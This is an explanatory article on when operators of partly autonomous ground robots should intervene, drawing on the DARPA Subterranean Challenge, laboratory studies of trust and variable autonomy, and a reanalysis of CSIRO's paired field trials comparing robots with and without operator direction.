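# When operators of partly autonomous ground robots should take control, and when intervention hurts performance

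## What does the operator control, and what does it mean to trust the robot the right amount?

Partly autonomous ground robots are wheeled, tracked or legged machines that can find their own way through unmapped places while a person, the operator, watches from a distance and may step in. Engineers build them to search mines, caves and damaged buildings where sending people first would be dangerous. The operator can drive the robot, give it a destination or leave it alone, and must keep choosing between these throughout the mission. Leaving it alone has become a realistic option. *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven outdoor missions in which a four-legged robot searched for objects and ran without operator intervention 97.6 per cent of the time. Those missions used a single robot above ground, inside a boundary that the researchers had set beforehand. The choice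 is harder underground, with several robots and a poor radio link.

In September 2021, one member of a team called CERBERUS supervised four legged robots from a base station in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky as they explored a course of tunnels, mock urban spaces and caves. Radio carries badly underground, so the supervisor's link to the robots was intermittent. *CERBERUS in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Miki and colleagues, 2022) describes the orders the supervisor could give. A robot could be told to explore within radio range, backtracking to a point with a connection if it strayed too far. It could also be told to explore beyond radio range for a fixed time and then return. The supervisor could instead send it to a frontier, the edge between mapped and unmapped space, and let it explore from there. As a last resort, the supervisor could pick an exact spot on the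 map for the robot to reach. While a robot was out of range, the supervisor could neither see what it was doing nor correct it. The four robots walked more than 1.7 kilometres in total and found 23 of the 40 objects hidden in the course.

That run was the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Much of the field evidence about operators comes from teams that entered it. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) gave each team a single Human Supervisor, the only person who could see the robots' maps and pictures and send commands to the robots. Up to four colleagues could change batteries, make repairs and talk to the supervisor, but could not look at anything the robots had sensed in the course. The deciding run lasted 60 minutes. A team earned one point for each artifact (a hidden object such as a backpack,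 a rope or a mannequin standing in for a survivor) if it named the right type and reported its position to within 5 metres. Each team could submit only 45 reports for 40 artifacts, so it had little room to guess. CERBERUS tied on 23 points with a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and won because it had reported its last artifact earlier. The rules state a preference for systems that work "without the need for substantive human interventions", and a parallel contest in simulation allowed no human input at all.

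The supervisor did much more than steer. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) explains that the CSIRO team's artifact-recognition software had to tolerate many false alarms to catch enough real objects. The operator therefore compared each detection's image with its location on the map before using up a report on it. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of the final, which concluded that supervisors made the missions possible through high-level commands and coordination but were also the weak point, because one person's mental workload could limit the whole team.

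### The modes of control

The CSIRO operator could choose among several modes of control, and most other systems offer some of these. The modes differ in how much they leave to the robot, and so in how much of the operator's attention they take.

| Mode | What the operator decides | What the robot does by itself | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | That the robot must halt | Nothing, until someone releases it | A moment, though the robot adds nothing to the search while it stands still |
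| Teleoperation | Every movement, usually with a joystick or gamepad | Little beyond keeping its balance | Nearly all of it, for one robot |
| Waypoint | A place on the map to reach | Finds a path and follows it | A short burst to place the point, then a check on arrival |
| Directed autonomy | Some of the tasks, or which areas come first | Picks the remaining tasks, plans routes and drives | Intermittent, spread over the whole team |
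| Full autonomy | Nothing about movement | Chooses where to explore and goes there | None for movement; artifact detections still need checking |

Teleoperation takes a lot of operator time because it ties one person to one robot. Kottege and colleagues describe a rival team, Coordinated Robotics, that entered an earlier round with very little autonomy. Its operator drove one robot at a time by live video. The operator drove a robot in until the link could no longer carry the video, backed it into range, left it there as a radio relay and drove the next robot past it. Earlier research that Robinson and colleagues cite suggests that one person can handle four to eight semi-autonomous robots, but often no more than one by direct control when the task is complex.

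The CSIRO team found directed autonomy the most effective mode in the competition. The robots' software keeps a shared list of jobs, most of them unexplored openings. The robots bid for each job, and it goes to the one best placed and equipped for it. The operator can add a job to the list, assign one to a particular robot, or draw a region on the map that raises the priority of everything inside it or of every path that crosses it. The last option works well at the mouth of a passage of unknown extent. In CSIRO's field trials, directed autonomy took up 70 per cent of mission time when an operator was in charge. It overlaps with waypoint control, because "go to this place" can itself be a job that the robots bid for. Both count as interventions, meaning any operator command that changes what the robot would otherwise have done, from a single waypoint to ten minutes on the joystick.

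Researchers use the term "workload" for what is labeled attention in the table. They usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which operators rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance.

The modes are levels of autonomy, which set how much of the robot's behaviour its software controls and how much the operator controls. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) distinguishes two arrangements for switching levels during a task. Under human-initiative control, only the operator can switch. In the paper's version, the operator either clicked a destination on a map for the robot to drive to or drove it with a joypad. Under mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the robot's software can switch. Chiou and colleagues built a program that tracks how well the navigation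 is going and changes the level when it infers that a change would help. Software that brakes before a wall while the operator drives is a weaker intervention, because it acts briefly without changing the level. The CERBERUS robots that turned round when they lost the radio were still under human initiative, because the supervisor had chosen that behaviour when giving the order.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

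Whether an operator leaves a robot in charge depends partly on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later robot studies have adopted, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another human acting on a person's behalf) will help the person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. A search operator, for example, has 60 minutes and a few costly robots, and could lose both by relying on the wrong robot.

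Reliance describes whether the operator leaves the robot in charge or takes over, regardless of how they feel about it. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who has watched a robot climb three ramps believes it can climb ramps, comes to trust it on ramps, and intends to leave it alone at the fourth. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance, because the operator may have no time to engage the autonomy or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own driving also affect the decision. An operator can also rely on a robot without trusting it, as when the robot has walked out of radio range and they can't take over.

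Some researchers prefer Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which makes trust an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, which compares the two definitions, connects them by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. This fits ground robots well, because an operator can think equally highly of a robot on a flat floor and beside a ditch, but reach for the joystick only at the ditch. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. A questionnaire records trust and a log of who was driving records reliance, so a study with only the log provides little evidence of how the operator felt.

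Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a machine's real capability calibration. Trust that exceeds this capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, where people rely on the machine when they shouldn't, while distrust tends to lead to disuse, where they reject abilities it has. The right amount of trust in a poor robot is therefore low. Trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution when it barely changes between a robot that seldom gets stuck and one that gets stuck at every second doorway. An operator may also trust a robot with some functions and not others, such as mapping a tunnel but not squeezing through a gap in it.

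After a mission, one of the CSIRO operators described something close to this last kind of calibration. He said he would leave the robots alone except in narrow gaps, where he would watch them and take over when necessary. An earlier mission without operator input suggests he was right that the robots had trouble with narrow gaps. In that mission, an obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots made little progress beyond it. His rule suited those robots on that course, but it would become outdated if they got better at planning paths through gaps.

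People often cite the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident as an example of undertrust. Chiou and colleagues note that lack of trust led responders to use pure teleoperation, although the robots had some autonomous abilities. This shows low trust, but it was undertrust only if the autonomy would have coped inside a wrecked reactor building, and nobody tried it. A better example comes from a CSIRO operator, who told Robinson and colleagues about a cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy, took over by hand, and rolled the robots over, damaging them. He concluded that the autonomy had by now earned more trust than the operators gave it.

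Clear overtrust in a ground robot is harder to find. Lee and See's examples come from elsewhere, such as the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The nearest ground-vehicle case is a small experiment by Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, in *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*. Eleven people supervised a simulated vehicle on a fixed route, took the controls when it met a blocked road or rough ground, then handed them back. They often tried to hand back control too early, for instance before they had fully cleared the obstacle, and the vehicle refused. They learned from the refusals to wait for a straight stretch of road. Asking a vehicle to take over where it cannot drive looks like overtrust, but some participants may not have known the rule for handing over. The "robot" was also a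 human driver in another booth, hidden from participants and trained by the researchers to behave like a robot, so its limits were partly scripted.

### What it means for an intervention to hurt

The rolled robots in the cave look like plain proof of a harmful intervention. Strictly, they are not quite that, because the same robots might have rolled over under their own control a minute later. An intervention hurts when the mission goes worse than it would have gone without it. Write $Y_1$ for the result of the mission if the operator steps in at some moment, and $Y_0$ for the result if the operator lets the robot carry on from that same moment. The effect of the intervention is

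$$Y_1 - Y_0,$$

and the intervention hurts if this number is negative. The result can be artifacts found, area covered or robots still working at the end, and an intervention may help on one count and hurt on another. It also has to be the result for the whole team. An operator who spends three minutes freeing one robot by joystick has rescued that robot, and may have missed a detection from another one in the meantime.

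Operators can't directly compare the results of intervening and not intervening, because only one of them ever happens. Robinson and colleagues describe a mission whose rules forbade the operator to intervene. He watched a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, walk into a grassy area and fall. He said afterwards that he would have moved it away, and that this might have prevented the fall. But even though he had about 100 runs of experience and had seen the whole incident, he was "not fully sure" whether intervening would have helped.

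Comparing mission scores by number of interventions doesn't solve the problem either. Operators step in when a robot is already in difficulty, so missions with many interventions can score badly even if every intervention helped. The CSIRO field trials partly addressed this by running the same course with and without an operator, but a difference in total scores between the two kinds of run can't be attributed to any one command.

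A simulator can get closer to the definition. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel layouts, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they chose to act. Each person could place one waypoint per layout, and the simulation stopped there. The researchers then ran it forward from that point and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered without intervention. This gives an estimate of both $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for each decision. Some of the novices' waypoints made the robot cover less ground than it did alone, although novices as a group did not differ significantly from the robot without intervention. The design excludes much of real supervision because it used one robot, did not let operators correct a bad waypoint with a second one, and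 used ground covered as a proxy for objects found.

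## How do operators decide whether to drive a robot themselves or give it a goal?

During a mission, operators choose between placing a waypoint, picking up the joystick and doing nothing by quickly guessing what the robot will do if left alone. The most detailed account of how experts make that guess comes from the CSIRO field trials, where Robinson and colleagues interviewed two operators for about ten minutes after each of twelve half-hour missions. On each course, an operator first ran a mission with full control over three or four robots, a mix of Spots and tracked vehicles. He then watched the robots search the same course without him, so he could compare the two missions.

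### Why the experts overruled the robots

Operators repeatedly cited saving time as a reason to drive a robot themselves. A robot driving itself needs time to plan, and its software ties its top speed to its distance from the planned path. One operator said he could bypass both and drive at full speed. The other described briefly using the joystick to move a robot along when nearby obstacles had slowed it down. The robots would probably have reached their goals eventually, but taking over saved minutes.

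Narrow passages gave a stronger reason to intervene, because some robots never got beyond them. In the mission where an obstacle had narrowed a passage, one robot got through but then stopped because the software hadn't generated a task for it on the other side. The operator said that driving it a little way past the spot would have restarted task generation, but that a couple of waypoints would probably have worked too. He would have handled a zigzag corridor on the same course by placing one waypoint at its far end. In both places, the robot needed a goal more than it needed manual driving. By contrast, at a tight doorway in the next mission, the robot had already tried to get through several times before the operator took over. He thought it might still have got in by itself, but only after a long wait.

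Operators also stepped in when the robots were going to reach an area too late. One operator complained that the robots would have to "burn through" all their other unexplored openings before they got to the part of the course he cared about. Open ground made this worse because the software treated it as a huge frontier and kept sending robots back to places the operator considered finished. Logs from four earlier one-hour runs in natural caves support this account. Operators there used the joystick for under nine minutes in total, to send robots to new parts of the map.

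Some decisions depended on knowing which robot suited which ground. One operator said his hardest decision was choosing between Spots and tracked vehicles. He wanted a Spot in the tunnel because it was good at exploring nooks and side branches. After one robot had explored a playground, he kept the others out because he knew it had big rocks with gaps that could trap a foot, a danger the robots' sensing was too coarse to detect. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on how to judge terrain for remotely driven robots, describes the opposite risk: a person's judgement of the ground may not match the robot's physical limits, which can erode trust and trigger overrides. The operator probably knew better than the robots about the playground, but an operator who misjudges what a robot can climb will feel just as sure.

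The operators sometimes sent a second robot after the first as insurance, which they could want even when they expected the first to succeed. After one mission without operator input, an operator praised a Spot that had cleared a whole tunnel by itself, but pointed out that nobody could have done anything if it had broken down there.

Nearly all of these reasons explain why an operator would overrule the robots' plan, but few explain why he would use a joystick to do it, since he could usually set a waypoint or a priority region instead.

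### A last resort that is also the fastest option

The operator who ran the seventh mission said teleoperation was for when a robot can't do what you need. He thought it was a bad idea with several robots running, because he could do nothing else while holding the joystick. If one tracked vehicle needed help through a door while the other needed driving to the top of a hill, he would have to choose between them, and he would favour a robot that needed only ten seconds of help before he could switch it back to autonomy.

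In the same interview, he said that taking the controls was always faster if he had good communications. He had done so near the end of the mission, when he knew time was running out. His Spot had fallen into a ditch with about ten minutes left, and a tracked vehicle wasn't making fast enough progress.

The two statements are compatible because what the operator gives up by driving changes during a mission. A good radio link lets him drive at full speed, but driving one robot still takes his attention away from the others. Early on, three robots are finding things and each needs an occasional decision, so he gives up a lot by driving one of them for ten minutes. Near the end, with one robot on its side and little time for the others to reach anything new, he gives up much less. "Last resort" therefore fairly describes his policy for the first twenty minutes, but it poorly predicts what he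 would do in the last ten.

He also said that "panic" made him switch from autonomy to teleoperation, and added that he knew there were things left to find. The other operator said he was in a worse mood during the fifth mission than the day before because of trouble with the robots, and felt more of a need, or at least a wish, to intervene. He couldn't tell whether this was because of his temperament or the harder course. In that mission he noticed an unexplored branch late and sent a robot there with a waypoint. He said the robot did a reasonably good job of getting there, but he decided it was too slow, took the controller and drove it as fast as he could. He still ran out of time before finishing the branch.

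A hard course, a bad mood and time pressure all pushed him towards driving the robot himself, so the episode can't show which of them mattered. The urge to take over doesn't seem to require an emergency, though. When he had to watch a mission without intervening, he found it less stressful than operating but more frustrating, because he wanted to jump in and help.

The operators spent little of their time driving the robots themselves, averaging 2 minutes and 3 seconds per mission and never much more than three minutes. (Robinson and colleagues give the share of mission time as 7.6 per cent in one place and 1.25 per cent in another.) Most of what the operators said about teleoperation comes from one man's interview after the seventh mission, so it may not represent expert operators in general. The answers may also reflect conditions on the course, where a safety observer with an emergency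 stop followed each robot. One operator said he didn't concentrate much on safety because he knew people were watching. An operator without that help might step in far more often to protect the robots.

### Preference, context and falling performance

*Human-initiative variable autonomy* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) analysed how people in a laboratory experiment switched between driving a robot and giving it destinations. Chiou's doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (2017), describes the experiment in full. Twenty-three people took a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back. They did this once by joystick, once by clicking destinations on a map (waypoint control, which the thesis calls autonomy) and once free to switch between the two.

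The researchers impaired each mode in turn. In one part of the maze they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which could stop the robot when it was navigating for itself. In another they made driving hard by giving the operator cards showing pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asking whether the two shapes were identical or mirror images. A sensible operator would therefore drive through the noise and hand over to the robot when the cards appeared. People finished fastest when they could switch modes, so at least some of their switches were good. They averaged 414 seconds, compared with 430 by joystick alone and 484 by waypoints alone.

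From these trials, Chiou drew three factors behind a switch:

- **Preferred level.** Operators have a level of autonomy that they return to by instinct. It may reflect how far they trust the software or how much they like to be in control.
- **Context.** Operators switch because they expect trouble. Someone who sees noise creeping into the laser readings may take over before the robot slows down.
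- **Falling performance.** The robot is already doing badly, so the operator tries the other mode.

The CSIRO interviews fit this scheme fairly well. Operators kept robots out of the playground because of the context, and they took over at the tight door because performance was falling. Mood is harder to place because it seems to change an operator's preferred level from one day to the next, and the scheme allows for that only if preferences can change.

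Preferences differ widely between people. Participants in the maze spent an average of 63 per cent of their time under waypoint control, but one group split its time evenly and another mostly drove the robot themselves. Participants switched between waypoint control and the joystick about ten times per run. One man switched 37 times, taking the joystick at almost every corner because he felt the robot handled corners badly, even where this gained him nothing.

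Professional habits can also shape which approach operators prefer. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024) describes trials with people who dismantle illegal drug laboratories. They liked being able to take control, but felt more comfortable with "teleoperation first, autonomy second" than with the reverse, because putting autonomy first was a big step from how they already used robots. Even on a mission they drove entirely themselves, they saw a use for autonomous navigation when they reached the end of a room, where it could take the robot to the next unexplored room or back to the start.

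### Does performance explain the switching?

Chiou found no significant correlation between how often people switched and how well they did, or between their share of time under waypoint control and how well they did. He concluded that operators switch partly for reasons unrelated to performance. The conclusion is probably right, but this is weak evidence for it. The thesis reports a correlation of −0.43 between the number of switches and the time taken, and calls it non-significant. The usual test for a correlation among 23 people gives

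$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = -0.43\sqrt{\frac{21}{1-0.43^2}} \approx -2.18,$$

which lies just beyond the threshold of ±2.08 and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. Taken at face value, people who switched more finished sooner. One person with 37 switches can have a large effect on a correlation this size, so it would be unwise to make much of it in either direction.

The inference is also flawed, because the correlation between switching and completion time could be close to zero even if operators switched only when performance dropped. If every switch made up for the drop, an operator who met more trouble would switch more often but finish at about the same time as everyone else.

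Individual switches provide better evidence. Some participants expected the cards and handed over control before they appeared, and the man at the corners took over where the robot was performing adequately. Chiou and colleagues also found that performance only partly explained the switches when they built an early program to change modes automatically. The program responded only to a shortfall in the robot's speed, and although they tuned it to match the moments when people had switched, it switched far too often in a pilot test.

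A log of takeovers is therefore a poor record of robot failures, because some takeovers reflect only the operator's preferences or fears. Much of the switching may also continue after the robot's navigation improves, because an operator who takes every corner by hand won't find out that the robot has become good at corners.

Operators use different cues when deciding whether to hand control back. In the simulated vehicle experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants took over mainly because of the vehicle's speed and the severity of the obstruction, but the vehicle's earlier refusals to take control back influenced when they tried to return it. Some deliberately kept driving longer while they worked out what the vehicle could do. Participants it had refused often early on were still guessing, well into the trial, whether to leave an obstacle to the vehicle or handle it themselves. A bad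 early experience with handing back control can therefore lead operators to drive more later, even if the vehicle drives no worse.

### Trust, understanding and locus of control

If the level of autonomy operators prefer reflects trust, people who trust the robot more should drive it less. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) looked for this link in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*. They also measured locus of control, a personality trait that describes how far people believe that what happens to them depends on their own actions (internal) rather than on luck or powerful others (external). People with a strongly internal locus might be expected to prefer to drive the robot themselves.

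Twenty students and staff at the University of Birmingham each guided a simulated robot to a victim and back five times. Ten used human-initiative control and ten used mixed-initiative control, in which software could also change the mode. Each run included 30 seconds of laser noise and 30 seconds of the shape-matching task, at random times. After every run, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5: two about trust in the robot, two about trust in themselves, and two about shared understanding, or how well they thought they and the robot understood each other's intentions. They completed a locus-of-control questionnaire beforehand and the NASA-TLX at the end.

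The researchers set out two main hypotheses and two exploratory ones.

| Hypothesis | Human-initiative group | Mixed-initiative group |
|---|---|---|
| Operators trust the system | Supported: average trust in the robot 4.39 out of 5 | Supported: 4.71 out of 5 |
| Trust grows with use | Not supported: 4.35 in the first run, 4.55 in the last, not a significant change | Supported: 4.6 in the first run, 4.9 in the last |
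| Trust and understanding affect performance, workload and switching (exploratory) | People who trusted themselves more reported less workload (ρ = −0.79) | People who reported better understanding switched less (ρ = −0.66) and finished sooner (ρ = −0.72) |
| Locus of control affects trust, performance and switching (exploratory) | A more internal locus went with less trust in the robot (ρ = −0.67), but not with performance, switching or use of autonomy | No link found |

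In both groups, trust in the robot had no significant correlation with the share of time that people left it navigating by itself. Neither did locus of control, so people with an internal locus seemed willing enough to hand over control. But the experiment could easily have missed a real link, because each group had only ten people and there was little variation among them. Nearly everyone trusted the robot and used its navigation for most of the run, about 80 per cent of the time in one group and 77 per cent in the other, and nobody scored in the external range for locus of control.

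The correlations it did find are fragile too. The researchers compared three attitude scales and a locus-of-control score with six measures of performance and behaviour in two separate groups, which makes about fifty comparisons. Chance alone would make two or three of them significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the researchers found four. The correlation between understanding and switching is at least plausible. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), a companion analysis of the same experiment, found that people got faster with practice and the total number of switches fell. Some switching may happen because people are still learning what the robot will do next. The link could also run the other way, if people whose trials went smoothly concluded that they must have understood the robot.

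A later experiment suggests that the effect of trust depends on what operators know about the robot's surroundings. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) had people search an outdoor arena with a real wheeled robot, once with an ordinary display and once with added warnings about radiation, laser noise and signs of human activity. Participants who had little trust in the system mostly left it in autonomous mode with the ordinary display, but mostly drove it themselves with the warnings. Ruan and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the robot prefer to drive only if they feel they know what is around it. This would explain why they left the robot in autonomous mode with the ordinary display, since people who trust neither the robot nor their own picture of the scene have no good reason to take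 over.

The pattern comes from curves fitted to 14 people's results, and the overall difference in driving time between the two displays was not significant. The paper's abstract describes the relation differently, saying that the warnings encouraged people with *higher* trust to drive more. The researchers had advised participants to switch to teleoperation when the situation changed, so some of the driving simply followed that advice. They also excluded one participant who never used the autonomous mode, explaining that she had "zero trust in any robot system". Excluding her was reasonable in a comparison of displays, but she was the clearest case in the study of trust determining the choice.

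### How far can the operators' reasons be believed?

The CSIRO operators were judging their own interventions on robots that their own team had developed, so they had reason to want both themselves and the autonomy to look good. They are the best available witnesses to why they took over, for example because the robot was slow. But they, like anyone else, can only guess whether taking over saved time, because that depends on what the robot would have done otherwise.

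The detection times allow a rough check of some of these guesses. In the seventh mission, where the operator could intervene, the robots took 18 minutes and 35 seconds to detect twelve of the artifacts that later counted. On the same course without him, they took 24 minutes and 11 seconds, which fits his view that he saved time. But with him, they didn't detect the fourteenth until 29 minutes and 31 seconds, more than two minutes later than they did alone, and both missions ended with 14. His lead disappeared in the part of the mission where he said he had turned to the joystick because it was faster. The fallen Spot may explain that, and one pair of missions isn't enough to be sure.

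The other operator overestimated how much he could have gained by taking control. After watching the robots work alone in the second mission, he said that he would have scored two extra points if he could have jumped in. In the final results, the robots scored 15 of the 16 artifacts on that course, so only one more point was available. He may have been going by the live score, which the researchers later corrected for some artifacts.

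The operators revised their opinions after seeing the robots work without help. The man who had taken over at the tight door watched the software handle doors in the next mission, and said he would probably have done more damage by taking over. He also said his earlier interventions would have saved only a little time. He was speaking in hindsight, just after a good run, so he may have overcorrected. The operators' admissions about panic and mood are easier to believe, because they were unflattering and didn't require knowing what the robots would have done without intervention.

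## Do robots search better with an operator than alone?

In the CSIRO field trials, robots found 90 of 96 artifacts when an operator could direct them and about 80 when the operator could only watch. Most of that gap comes from one pair of missions, in which a narrow passage stopped the robots. In the other five pairs, the robots did almost as well alone.

### Four runs in natural caves

Robinson and colleagues started with logs from an earlier trial. After the pandemic led DARPA to cancel the cave round of its competition, the CSIRO team staged its own in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland. It made four one-hour runs, all with an operator. Each run scored four points, one per artifact, for a total of 16 out of 44. Ground robots detected 14 of the 16, and the operator found the other two by inspecting the map.

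The researchers credit the operator with two extra detections because he sent robots to new areas in two of the runs. This is plausible, but nobody tested the robots in the caves without an operator, so the robots might have reached those areas later by themselves. The other two runs ended on the same score, one of them with the least driving of the four. Because the operators drove so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed them at all.

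### Twelve missions in matched pairs

The team tested this over three days at CSIRO's site in Brisbane. Each day they rearranged fences, barriers and barrels into a new course and hid 16 artifacts in it. Each operator did one pair of missions a day, the first with full control and the second as a spectator. Most missions used two tracked vehicles and one Spot, but Missions 3 and 4 had a second Spot. In the spectator missions, the operator launched the robots from a common starting point and could then only check their detections.

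The table lists the six pairs, based on the researchers' logs of when a robot first detected each artifact. The last two columns show how long each team took to reach the highest count that both achieved.

| Missions (with operator, alone) | Course | Found with operator | Found alone | Count both reached | Time with operator | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18:30 | 27:17 |
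| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 15:25 | 13:23 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 11:08 | 25:02 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 29:31 | 26:59 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 21:24 | 24:42 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 29:23 | 25:34 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 | | | |

The robots' solo total here is 79, but Robinson and colleagues give 81 in their text. That figure requires counting two artifacts from the end of Mission 8, which they also say did not score. A robot detected the first, a rope, 31 seconds before time ran out, but the operator reviewed it 43 seconds too late. The second, a helmet, was detected after the mission had ended. In the logs, however, the last helmet in Mission 11 counts even though it has no review or scoring time. Applying the same rule to both missions gives a gap of ten. The totals are 90 against 80 if everything a robot detected within the half-hour counts, or 89 against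 79 if the operator must also have reviewed or scored it in time.

### One narrow gap supplies most of the difference

Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the eleven artifacts that separate the totals in the table. Without them, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80. In Mission 6, where the robots got stuck at the narrowed passage, they found six artifacts in the first 12 minutes and 21 seconds, then nothing new for more than 12 minutes. They also lost a tracked vehicle for roughly the last seven minutes, after it pulled temporary fencing into its tracks.

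The gap did not stop the robots every time. In Mission 8, the same kind of team, alone on the same course, found 14 artifacts in time and two more just after the time limit. The robots' solo scores on one course ranged from 7 to 14, a spread as large as the biggest advantage any operator achieved. With that much variation, each condition needs several runs on a course to give a reliable average, and here each had two.

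Six pairs are weak evidence that operators help. The robots did better with an operator in three pairs and equally well in the other three. If operators made no difference, the three untied pairs would still all favour the same side a quarter of the time. The operator's benefit in the pair with the narrow gap is still easy to believe, because a waypoint or two would probably have set the robots exploring again. It is much harder to say how often a new site would contain such a gap.

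The timings are less favourable to the operators than the totals. The directed team reached the shared count first in three pairs, and the robots were faster alone in the other three. In missions 3 and 4, the robots working alone had 13 artifacts after 13 minutes and 23 seconds, two minutes ahead of the directed team, but found nothing more for the rest of the mission. The directed team had all 16 by 17 minutes and 34 seconds. On that course, having an operator helped find the last three artifacts but didn't speed up most of the search.

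### How large were the published gains?

Robinson and colleagues report that the human-robot teams found 10.52 per cent more artifacts, travelled 12.71 per cent further and covered 10.56 per cent more ground. Most readers would take these as improvements over the robots alone, but the arithmetic is slightly different. Write $H$ for the result with an operator and $A$ for the result without one. The published figures match

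$$\frac{H-A}{(H+A)/2},$$

which divides the difference by the mean of the two conditions. The usual measure of improvement divides by the baseline instead:

$$\frac{H-A}{A}.$$

| Measure, summed over six missions | With operator | Alone | Published gain | Gain over the robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts, including the two late finds | 90 | 81 | 10.52% | 11% |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m | 12.71% | 14% |
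| Ground covered, counted once | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² | 10.56% | 11% |

The correction slightly improves the result for the operators, and leaving out the late finds raises the gain in artifacts to 14 per cent. Both changes matter less than how unevenly the gain is spread across the pairs. The difference in ground covered is also uneven, since the directed and solo teams ended with similar coverage on every course except the one where the narrow gap delayed the robots.

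Distance is the weakest of the three measures, because a robot that wanders travels further than one that goes straight to unexplored ground. In Missions 1 and 2, the directed robots drove further than the solo ones but ended with about the same coverage. However, they detected their fifteenth artifact nearly nine minutes earlier according to the logs, or eleven and a half minutes earlier according to the paper's text.

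### The cost in delay and effort

With an operator directing them, the robots detected their first artifact after an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds alone. But the operator took longer to deal with what they found. On average, a detection waited 1 minute and 43 seconds for him to look at it when he was directing the robots, and 1 minute and 8 seconds when he was only watching. He then took another 1 minute and 41 seconds to score it when directing, and 31 seconds when watching.

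In Mission 1, when the operator directed the robots, a tracked vehicle detected the mannequin on the first course after 43 seconds. But he didn't look at the detection until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and he scored it at 13 minutes and 50 seconds. In Mission 2, when he only watched, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, yet he scored it at 7 minutes and 44 seconds. Had the mannequin been a person, rescuers would have been told about six minutes later in Mission 1 than in Mission 2, even though the robots detected it sooner.

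Directing the robots and the order of the missions probably each caused some of that delay. The operator always had control in the first mission of a pair, and the artifacts stayed in the same places for the second. When he became a spectator in the second mission, he had already seen most of them and could recognise them faster. The CSIRO team had also never told its operators to keep these delays short.

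Both men found directing the robots harder work than watching them. On the NASA-TLX, they rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher than in the spectator missions, but their ratings of how well the mission had gone did not differ significantly. Repeated ratings from two people are weak evidence about operators in general, though directing three robots is probably more tiring than watching them.

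The safety record is too short to favour either condition. Robinson and colleagues count two safety stops with an operator and three without. With an operator, an observer stopped one robot as it tried to climb a steep ramp, and a Spot fell into a ditch. Without an operator, one robot caught on equipment, another pulled in the fencing, and a Spot fell in the grass, which counted although nobody had pressed the stop. The researchers report one stop per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 without, a 34 per cent reduction in the rate of stops. But three or four robots in six half-hour missions total only about 570 minutes per condition, so the true intervals must be nearer 285 and 190 minutes. This correction barely changes the percentage, which still rests on a difference of one event.

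Losing robots didn't always hurt the search much. In Mission 2, the fallen Spot was out of action for about the last 13 minutes and one of the two tracked vehicles for the last six and a half. The remaining robots still brought the total to 15, the same as the directed team, which lost no robots.

### What the robots alone still got from people

The solo robots moved on their own, but an operator checked every detection in both conditions. The trials therefore measure the value of letting an operator direct the robots. They can't show how a team of robots would perform with nobody at the base station.

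The rules for checking detections also differed. An operator with full control could correct an artifact's type or position before reporting it, while a spectator could only confirm detections that were already right, even if he could have fixed a wrong one from the picture. One operator said that such a correction in Mission 1 earned a point the robots couldn't have scored without him. After Mission 4, an operator noticed that an artifact the software had missed was visible in another picture. On these accounts, perhaps two of the eleven artifacts separating the conditions came from a person reading pictures and maps, which doesn't require driving a robot or even placing a waypoint.

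The CSIRO robots can carry radio relays and drop them along the way, but an operator has to order each drop, so the solo robots could not have placed them. The team therefore also put the relays out beforehand, which gave both conditions reasonable communications across the course. The operator had a better link than he could expect in a mine, where many chances to help would come when the robots were out of radio range. The safety observers protected the robots in both conditions.

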